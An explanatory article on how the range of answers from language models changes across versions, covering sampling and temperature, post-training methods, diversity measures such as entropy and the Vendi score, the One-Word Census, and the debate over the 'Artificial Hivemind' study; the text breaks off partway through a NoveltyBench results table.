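# How the range of answers from language models changes between versions

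## What does it mean for a model's range of answers to narrow?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give nearly the same answer each time someone asks them the same open question. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, several times each, to "pick a word". "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers, and the next most common word, "apple", made up about 5%.

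Researchers use the term output diversity for how widely a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Its opposite is answer concentration, the share of all answers that one or a few of them take. The most common answer to a prompt is the modal answer. For example, if a model answers a prompt with "serendipity" more often than with anything else, "serendipity" is the modal answer. People now use language models for writing, advice and ideas, and researchers increasingly study whether the range of answers shrinks from one version to the next and, if so, which part of training is responsible.

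### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes the steps. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A procedure called decoding then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text.

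A language model can generate text by taking the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt then gives the same answer, as long as nothing else changes. Chatbots more often sample, which means that the software picks each token at random, and a token's chance of being picked equals the probability the model assigns it. A single pick can change everything after it. If a model has written "Time is a", picking "river" leads to one metaphor and picking "thief" leads to another.

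Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between tokens, so the favourite wins more often. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps and gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service program has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below follows from their figures. It is the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives the chance that two separate draws produce the same step.

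| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask for details | Deny request | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

Raising the temperature has a limited effect on the range of answers. It never changes the order of the tokens by probability, and it barely changes a very lopsided distribution. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99% and its only alternative 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, so the model still picks the more likely token 91% of the time. Higher temperatures also make unsuitable tokens more likely, so long answers start to lose coherence.

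A model's range of answers narrows when probability moves from many answers onto a few while the prompt and sampling settings stay the same. The settings must stay the same because lowering the temperature can also make a model repeat itself. Keeping them fixed is hard with commercial models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sets. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should remove nearly all variation, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. Answers can also differ for reasons other than sampling. Hydari and Iqbal list small numerical differences that depend on how a server groups its requests, changes in the material a system retrieves, and changes of model version.

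### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may well produce a list of further questions. Post-training, which usually has several stages, turns a base model into an assistant.

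Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will choose, then adjust the language model until its answers earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that an automatic check confirms, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests.

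According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), SFT followed by a reward model and reinforcement learning became the standard method, with DPO as the best-known shortcut. The choice between human and automatic rewards depends largely on the task. The developers of Mellum 2 chose RLVR because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their training set. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), this let them avoid using a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the useful signal. No program can check whether a poem is good, so developers still rely on people's preferences for open questions. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow pool of people who supply those preferences among the main limitations of RLHF.

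Most companies keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by training on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents. The team turned the resulting base model into one version that reasons at length before it answers and another that answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, but with different data. A third version went through only RLVR. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

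Training stages overlap, and their order varies between developers. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so even their "base" model was already trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. Their reinforcement learning also covers general chat, where no strict check exists. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, compares OLMo 2, which went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, with the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, which had reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after both. A finding about the DPO stage in one model family may therefore not apply to another, because DPO starts from a differently trained model.

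### Three questions that need separate answers

Public complaints that AI "all sounds the same" tend to combine three separate questions: whether one model repeats itself, whether different models give similar answers, and whether either of these changes between versions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) distinguished repetition within one model from similarity across models, and reported a great deal of both. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much those measurements establish in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

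The "serendipity" figure shows why this distinction is needed. The word could make up 46% of all answers because 46% of the models gave it every time and the others never did. A user tired of "serendipity" would then have to switch models to get a different word. The share could also be 46% because every model gave the word a little under half the time. In that case, asking the same model again would often produce a different word, and switching models wouldn't improve the odds. The pooled share is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much each model's answers vary.

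Within-model diversity (the variation among one model's own answers) and between-model similarity can change independently over time. In an invented example, someone asks each of two successive versions of a model ten times to name a fruit, when nearly all other models answer "apple".

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | apple 6, pear 2, plum 1, fig 1 | fig 10 |
| Share of the version's own modal answer | 60% | 100% |
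| Share that match other models' usual answer | 60% | 0% |

Version 2 repeats its own answers far more often than version 1 does, and gives the same answers as other models far less often. Both "less diverse" and "more original" would therefore be accurate descriptions of the change. If the two versions' results were swapped, the newer version's answers would be more varied but also more like those of other models.

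Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked to name a cheese, while the usual answer among the other models in Parikh's panel was "cheddar". A model can therefore repeat itself and still differ from other models. The range of answers can also change within a lineage, meaning the successive releases of one developer's model family. V3-0324, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in only 7. The newer release had the wider range on that measure, which is a reason not to assume that every lineage changes in the same direction.

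### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's answers on one or a few of the many it could give. In statistics, the mode is the most common value in a set. The term comes from earlier work on image generators, and a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus was the first to describe the effect in tuned language models. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NOVELTYBENCH*, explain it by comparing models with people. If you ask five people for a joke, you will probably hear five different jokes, but if you ask a model repeatedly to recommend a film, you often get variations on the same few suggestions.

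The term "model collapse" sounds almost identical but means something else. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

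Rare cases disappear first because a random sample is more likely to miss them. Suppose one word in every thousand of the original text is "gossamer", and the next model learns from a random sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample contains no "gossamer" is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. For a word ten times rarer, it is about 90%. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output and reproduces exactly the frequencies it finds there, a lost word can never come back, and after enough generations only one word is left.

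Shumailov and colleagues also ran the process on a small language model. They trained the first generation on Wikipedia text and each later generation on text from the one before it. The model's predictions of real text got worse over the generations, but only slightly when a random 10% of the original text stayed in the training data. Later generations also produced passages that the original model would never have produced, so the process adds errors as well as removing variety.

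Researchers disagree about how much model collapse threatens real models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of the term. One of them, the disappearance or blurring of distinct groups in the real data, is sometimes called "mode collapse", which explains some of the confusion. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all earlier data at each round and train only on synthetic text, which developers do not do. They do take the loss of rare cases seriously. The literature review in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) similarly cites several studies in which keeping old real and synthetic data prevented complete collapse.

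Mode collapse can appear in a single model after one course of training, even if humans wrote all the training data. So if "serendipity" dominates today's answers, that isn't evidence that models have been degrading by training on each other's output.

### When a narrow range is welcome

If a model is asked for 17 × 24 a hundred times, it should ideally answer 408 every time, because any other answer would be a mistake. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) argues that sameness helps in some tasks and hurts in others, so researchers should judge it task by task, and that attempts to increase diversity everywhere risk adding it where nobody wants it. Even within one task, some parts of an answer can need to vary while others stay the same, as when a student who did not follow the first explanation of a sum wants a different explanation with the same total.

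When a user asks for ideas, varied answers are more useful than repeated ones. Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and they give repeated answers no value. By that standard, someone who asks for a café name ten times and keeps getting the same three names has received three ideas, even if the wording around them changes. Likewise, a story that changes only a character's name does not count as a new story.

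Some of their test prompts fall between these cases. One tells the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Every whole number from 1 to 20 is a valid reply, but a model that always replies "14" is not simulating a roll, and this fault is visible only across many replies. Another prompt asks for a capital city in Africa. "Nairobi" is correct, and a person who asks only once loses nothing by getting that answer. The repetition is a problem, if at all, for a person who asks again hoping for a different city, or for a large population in which everyone who asks gets Nairobi.

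## How is the range of answers measured?

A single reply can't show the range of a model's answers, so researchers give the model the same prompt many times and reduce the variety in its answers to a number. Their measures differ mainly in what counts as a different answer. Some count different words, while others count different meanings, contradictory claims or answers that a user would gain from seeing. As a running example, suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time, of which eight compare time to a river, one to a thief and one to a weaver.

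### Distinct word sequences

The measures that take the least compute are based only on wording. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* neighbouring words, and the distinct-n score of a set of answers is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like a stream" contain eight, all different, so they score 1. The second pair scores higher even though it expresses one idea in two ways and the first pair expresses two separate ideas.

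Distinct-n also falls as answers get longer, because long texts reuse a limited vocabulary. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), post-training tends to make answers longer, so a simple comparison can show a loss of variety when only the length has changed. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2025), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, handle this by drawing 40,000 n-grams from every model's output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, instead divide the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws, which allows for the extra repetition in longer texts. For example, 100 random draws from a vocabulary of 1,000 words would produce about 95 different words on average, while 1,000 draws would produce only about 632.

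### Entropy and the effective number of answers

When answers fall into clear categories, their shares are enough to measure diversity. If *pᵢ* is the share of answer *i*, the entropy of the set is

*H* = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same, and it rises as the answers become more numerous and more evenly spread. The ten metaphors have shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, so

*H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64

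The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 would give the same quantity in bits.

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which here is 1.9. The set has three metaphors but is only about as diverse as one with two equally common metaphors. The measure comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species. In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) prefer it to plain entropy because its values are easier to compare. If a model goes from 1,000 equally common claims to 500, the effective number halves, while the entropy falls only from 6.9 to 6.2 nats.

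Ecologists also use versions that give rare answers more or less weight. Counting each distinct answer once, however rare, gives 3 for the metaphors. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares gives common answers more weight, and the result is 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 1.5. Three studies could thus correctly report 3, 1.9 and 1.5 for the same ten answers.

An effective number near 2 could also come from a set split evenly between two metaphors, so Schaeffer and colleagues read it together with the share of the most common answer. They also had to decide what counts as one answer. They requested 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 132 of the replies offered several metaphors to choose from. The effective number was 6.2 when they counted every metaphor offered, and 1.9 when they kept only the replies that gave one.

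### Average distance between embeddings

Stories and essays rarely fall into ready-made categories. For these, researchers often use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) meant to represent its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For *K* answers with vectors *e₁* to *e_K*, the average distance is

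*D* = 1 − [2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] Σ cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers and the bracket divides by the number of pairs. Karouzos and colleagues use this formula. Guo and colleagues halve the distance to keep it between 0 and 1, so the two papers' figures are on different scales.

Average similarity can hide how the answers are distributed. Suppose that in a large set of metaphors, 80% use one idea, 10% use a second and 10% use a third, and that two metaphors have a similarity of 1 if they share an idea and 0.4 if they don't. Then 66% of pairs share an idea, so the average similarity is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.4, or about 0.8. A set of mild rewordings of a single idea, in which every pair has a similarity of 0.8, has the same average. Schaeffer and colleagues make this objection to conclusions drawn from average similarity alone. Interpreting a similarity score also requires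 something to compare it with, such as answers people wrote.

Two sentences can have similar embeddings even when their meanings are opposite. Wright and colleagues compared "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" with the same sentence using "is not" and found a similarity of 0.94. When they instead replaced "information theory" with "quantum theory", which makes the claim false, the similarity was still about 0.8.

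The result also depends on which embedding model researchers use. The tool *emb-diversity* (2026) includes 22 embedding-based measures because the field has no standard one, and users can change the embedding model to measure variety in style, meaning, language or speaker. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating embedding-based scores as general measures of diversity without establishing which kind they capture. A more specialised model doesn't always help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested two general embedding models and two designed for computer code on solutions to maths problems. With all four, cosine distance reliably showed whether solutions took different approaches only when the text was also plainly different.

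### The Vendi score

The Vendi score extends the effective number to answers that are partly alike. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table of the similarity between every pair of *n* answers, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. They divide the table by *n* and compute its eigenvalues, numbers that describe how far the answers vary in independent directions. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the entropy formula:

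Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.4, so the pair counts as 1.4 answers. If the river metaphors were identical and completely different from the other two, the ten metaphors would score 1.9, the same as their effective number.

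Average distance rises more slowly as the number of ideas grows. With two, four and eight equally common and completely different ideas, the average distance in a large set of answers is about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends a variant of the Vendi score that is sensitive to rare items for measuring diversity, and another that is sensitive to repeated items for detecting duplicates.

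Any error in the similarities also affects the Vendi score calculated from them. The two opposite sentences about Claude Shannon have a similarity of 0.94, so they count as only 1.1 answers. Karouzos and colleagues compute their Vendi scores and average distances from the same embeddings, so they warn that agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

### Contradictions between answers

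Another approach is to check whether answers contradict each other. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses a classifier trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair of answers scores 1 for a contradiction, −1 for an implication and 0 for neither, and the diversity of the set is the sum of these scores. In the paper's example, replies to a remark about hand-me-down clothes include two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one implication, for a total of 1.

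Karouzos and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They then average the results and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply each other, a score of 1 means that implication and contradiction are equally probable on average, and a higher score means that contradiction is more probable.

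Contradiction is a good test for factual claims and opinions, and a classifier of this kind can detect a "not" that barely changes an embedding. It is less useful for poems or café names, because two very different poems or names usually neither imply nor contradict each other. Contradictions are also not always desirable. On prompts about contested values, one model in the study by Karouzos and colleagues kept contradicting itself while its phrasing became more uniform, and the researchers could not tell whether it was expressing several viewpoints or was simply incoherent.

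### Functionally different groups

Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if a user would benefit from seeing both. To apply this definition automatically, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. Their software sorts answers into groups by comparing each new answer with a randomly chosen member of each existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

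The distinct_k score, which is different from distinct-n, is the number of groups among *k* answers. The ten metaphors and a set split 4, 3 and 3 would both score 3, because the score doesn't depend on group size.

A companion score includes quality and the user's patience:

utility_k = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*ᵏ)] Σᵢ *p*ⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × *uᵢ*

Here *uᵢ* is the quality of answer *i*, which a reward model rates from 1 to 10, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it doesn't. The user asks for another answer with probability *p*, which the researchers set at 0.8. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2 out of 10. The score would rise by 1.8 if the second answer were new and equally good, but by only 0.3 if the tenth were the new one instead, because few users would ask for that many answers.

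Wright and colleagues sort individual claims rather than whole answers. A language model splits each answer into claims, and a classifier puts two claims in the same group if each implies the other. The researchers then compare versions of models by their effective number of claims. Language models can also do the sorting. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the idea behind each metaphor. They warn that language models used as judges tend to favour text resembling their own, and that their ratings change with the wording of the instructions.

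### The One-Word Census

Parikh avoided the problem of comparing long texts by asking for single words. The October 2026 version of the Census sends each of its 96 prompts to 105 models, eight times per model. Ninety-five of the prompts name a category, as in "Name a tree", and the other is "Pick a word". Every prompt asks for a one-word reply and is sent in a new conversation, with a requested temperature of 1.

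Software converts each reply to lower case, removes punctuation and keeps the last word, so "A common color is blue." becomes "blue". It also merges plurals and spelling variants. Two answers then match only if they are identical. The scoring uses no embeddings or judge. Parikh collected 78,708 of the 80,640 planned replies, and 99.5% of the collected replies were usable.

The main score is answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely a model's answers are among the answers of all the other models. Parikh calls those other answers the field. For an answer *a* to one prompt, the surprisal in bits is

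*s*(*a*) = −log₂ [(count of *a* in the field + 1) / (number of answers in the field + *V*)]

where *V* is the number of different answers that the field and the model gave between them. The field leaves out the model's own answers, so a model can't make its favourite word look common by repeating it. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have an infinite score.

With 105 models and eight runs each, the field for one prompt holds 832 answers from the other 104 models. Suppose these include ten distinct answers. An answer that appears 790 times scores −log₂(791/842), or about 0.09 bits. One that never appears scores −log₂(1/842), or about 9.7 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely in the field.

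A model's overall score is the average surprisal of all its answers, and a low average means conformity. A model that always gives the same rare word scores high, so surprisal doesn't directly measure a model's own range. Parikh therefore also reports self-distinctness, the number of different answers divided by the number of runs. Eight identical answers give 1/8, or 0.125. Two other scores measure the share of a model's answers that differ from the field's most common answer, and the share that no other model gave.

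A model's own range still affects its surprisal. If a model gives the common answer seven times and a completely new one once, its average surprisal for that prompt rises from 0.09 to about 1.3 bits. Across the 105 models, surprisal and self-distinctness had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Parikh also scored only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt, which lowered the correlation with self-distinctness to 0.66. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the original.

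Other checks test whether the ranking depends on the design. Removing a model's relatives from the comparison barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.993). When Parikh split the categories in half at random, the two halves gave rankings with a typical correlation of 0.87. Dropping the one-word instruction changed the ranking more, with a correlation of only 0.58 between the two versions. The most common answers mostly stayed the same, with "oak" at about 95% either way, but the leading painter was Picasso when models had to use one word and Vincent van Gogh when they didn't. The Census is therefore stronger evidence about which answers dominate than about a model's exact rank, and it does not cover tone, style or the structure of long answers.

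### Why the measures disagree

A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with the version that reasons at length, using prompts for stories. The corrected n-gram score, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A study that used only the n-gram score would have reported a large gain in diversity.

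Stasaski and Hearst compared several measures on two collections of replies that Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant had assembled. In one, a model wrote the replies at different temperatures. In the other, people wrote sets of replies that varied in wording and had either similar or different meanings. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the intended diversity.

| Measure | Model replies at different temperatures | Human replies with similar or different meanings |
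|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradictions, weighted by the classifier's confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Distinct n-grams detected changes in temperature better than human raters did, but were much worse at detecting changes in meaning. The contradiction score was much worse than human raters at detecting changes in temperature. It was about as good as they were at detecting changes in meaning, where the differences between embeddings, the contradiction score and human ratings were not statistically significant.

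More recent comparisons also show only partial agreement between measures. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares scores from a language-model judge, embeddings and n-grams for sets of ten creative answers. Correlations between the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.67. The n-gram scores were already close to their maximum for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3 out of 5, so they could hardly distinguish moderately varied sets from very varied ones.

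Two measures can disagree even when they use the same embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues ranked twelve topics for metaphors from least to most diverse. "Time" was the least diverse by average distance within each model, but it ranked eleventh and twelfth by two measures that count the directions in which answers vary. Most answers were close to the metaphor of time as a river, but the small differences between them were in many directions.

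Length and formatting can affect embeddings as well as word counts. In a pilot for the Census, Parikh used embeddings to compare free-form answers, and Baidu's ernie-4.5 looked like the most unusual model because of the length and layout of its answers. When it had to reply with one word, it was in the more conformist half of the panel and shared every answer with at least one other model.

Researchers can check whether answer length explains a difference in diversity. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts, the typical answer length ranged from 0.74 to 3 times the original. The wording that raised diversity most also produced the shortest answers, so greater length could not explain the gain. They conclude that no one has yet validated a measure of meaning against human judgements at the scale of today's studies. A result is more convincing if measures with different weaknesses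 agree on it.

### Settings and sample sizes

Parikh requested a temperature of 0 and counted a model as complying if its self-distinctness fell by at least 0.05. The 47 models that did not comply included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. WizardLM-2, a model tuned by Microsoft researchers, did comply, and fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, which moved it from fifth most unusual to last. Its unusual answers had come mostly from wide sampling rather than from its most likely answers being unusual.

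Surprisal also depends on reasoning settings. For 25 models that let users turn off step-by-step reasoning, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits with reasoning off. Differences between commercial models may therefore partly reflect how companies run them rather than their training.

Studies also use different temperatures. Zhang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1, while Karouzos and colleagues sample every model at 0.6, even though the developers of the base model recommend 1. Using the same temperature for every model makes comparisons within a study fairer, but scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

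Some studies collect only one answer per prompt. Guo and colleagues do this because they want to measure how varied a model's language is across many tasks. The method can't measure how much a model's answers to any one prompt vary. A model that told the same story every time it got a particular prompt would still look diverse across 10,000 different prompts, because its stories would differ from prompt to prompt.

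A few runs of the same prompt can miss rare answers. If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, the chance that it never appears in eight runs is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Over 50 runs, the chance falls to 8%. Small samples also limit the score, since ten answers can form at most ten groups. This makes a very diverse model look closer to a repetitive one than it is.

Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating coverage, the share of a model's output that belongs to groups already in the sample. If a sample of *n* claims has *f₁* groups that appear once and *f₂* that appear twice, the estimate is

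coverage = 1 − (*f₁*/*n*) × [(*n* − 1)*f₁* / ((*n* − 1)*f₁* + 2*f₂*)]

If a sample has 100 claims, with 20 groups seen once and 10 seen twice, its coverage is about 80%, so the next claim has about a 20% chance of belonging to a group the sample had missed. With 200 answers per topic, coverage ranged from 20% to 80% across models. The researchers therefore cut the larger samples down until all models had the same coverage before comparing their effective numbers of claims.

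## How concentrated are current models' answers?

The best-known evidence that models' answers are concentrated comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, but a critique from September 2026 argues that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Other studies also find strong concentration, and they avoid some of the disputed methods by using prompts that call for very short answers or by comparing models with people.

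### The Artificial Hivemind study

To test models on questions that people really ask, Jiang and colleagues selected 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the queries by whether they had one good answer or many. The 26,070 open-ended queries became a dataset called Infinity-Chat. About 58% of them ask for creative content, and about 15% ask for ideas.

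The researchers tested more than 70 models on 100 of these queries and describe 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p sampling at a threshold of 0.9. With this threshold, each token comes from the smallest set of likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Excluding the least likely tokens narrows the range of answers a little.

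For each model and query, the researchers calculated the average embedding similarity among the 50 answers. It was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. As a baseline, they paired answers at random from the whole pool, and those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models in Alibaba's Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from competing companies, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to advertise a set of iPhone cases.

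The study's main example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. The 25 models gave 1,250 answers, which appeared to form two clusters on a two-dimensional plot of their embeddings. The larger cluster centred on "time is a river" and the smaller on "time is a weaver".

### A harder baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the study's baseline is too easy to beat. The baseline uses random pairs of answers, which might pair an introduction to an invented religion with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Only about one such pair in 2,000 reaches a similarity of 0.8, which makes 0.8 look very high. But two sensible answers to the same question would be much more alike than a random pair, no matter who wrote them, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format.

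The critics therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used the original study's answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and identified different ideas in two ways. A clustering algorithm grouped the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of 100 answers to each of 15 prompts. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 using the clusters and 0.70 using Claude's labels.

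| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the clustering algorithm | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs from one model, as Jiang and colleagues report | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two particular answers share an idea. But some of the original effect remains, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The figures in the last row come from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The shares were at least as high with the study's usual settings.

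A weakness of the new baseline is that it contains only answers from models, so a style shared by all models would raise the baseline too. Style seems to matter little when the topics differ, since answers to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. It could still matter when the topic is the same, but only human answers to the same prompts could show whether it does. The critics tried to collect some for three prompts but didn't use them because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

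The two groups agree about the measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models on metaphors and found an average similarity of 0.805 among answers from the same model, in line with the original result. The groups disagree about how much of that similarity comes from repeated ideas and how much from answering the same question.

### One dominant metaphor

The claim about two clusters is weaker. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but a flat plot can show only two directions. In the critics' sample, those two directions captured between 25% and 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model. Capturing 90% took at least 60 directions. The critics also tried three kinds of clustering algorithm, and all three found more than two groups for every topic tested.

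The critics then used Claude Fable 5 instead of embeddings to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, which made the weaver less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The critics also labelled 2,150 answers from the original study, of which 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and 3.3% to weaving.

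Both samples have one dominant image and many rare ones, so "two clusters" is a poor description. The answers are still very concentrated, because a single metaphor appears in 80% or 90% of them. This result does not depend on any similarity threshold.

Time is also an unusually favourable example for the original argument. Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics, including love, travel and the internet, and time had the second-highest share of answers using its most common idea. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea made up an average of 48% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. That is still high for a request with so many possible answers, but far below the figures for time.

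People might also favour the river. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and models may have learned the habit from people. Even identical answers prove little without human answers to the same prompt, since many people would complete "as busy as a ..." with the same word.

The same problem affects another of the original study's measures. For each query, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if each model had its own style and ideas, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody knows what 25 independent human writers would score.

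Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, the month after the critique. They don't cite the critique, but they acknowledge in their list of limitations that the analysis may oversimplify creative expression and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variety. The critics also reject the original conclusion that the remedy has to come from training, because rewording the prompts increased the measured diversity.

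### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, counts functionally different answers, which is closer to what a user would notice than similarity is. The researchers wrote 100 of its 1,100 prompts and took the other 1,000 from WildChat. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models. The table shows some of these models, including those with the highest and lowest counts. The utility score combines variety with quality and has a maximum of 10.

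| Model | Different answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

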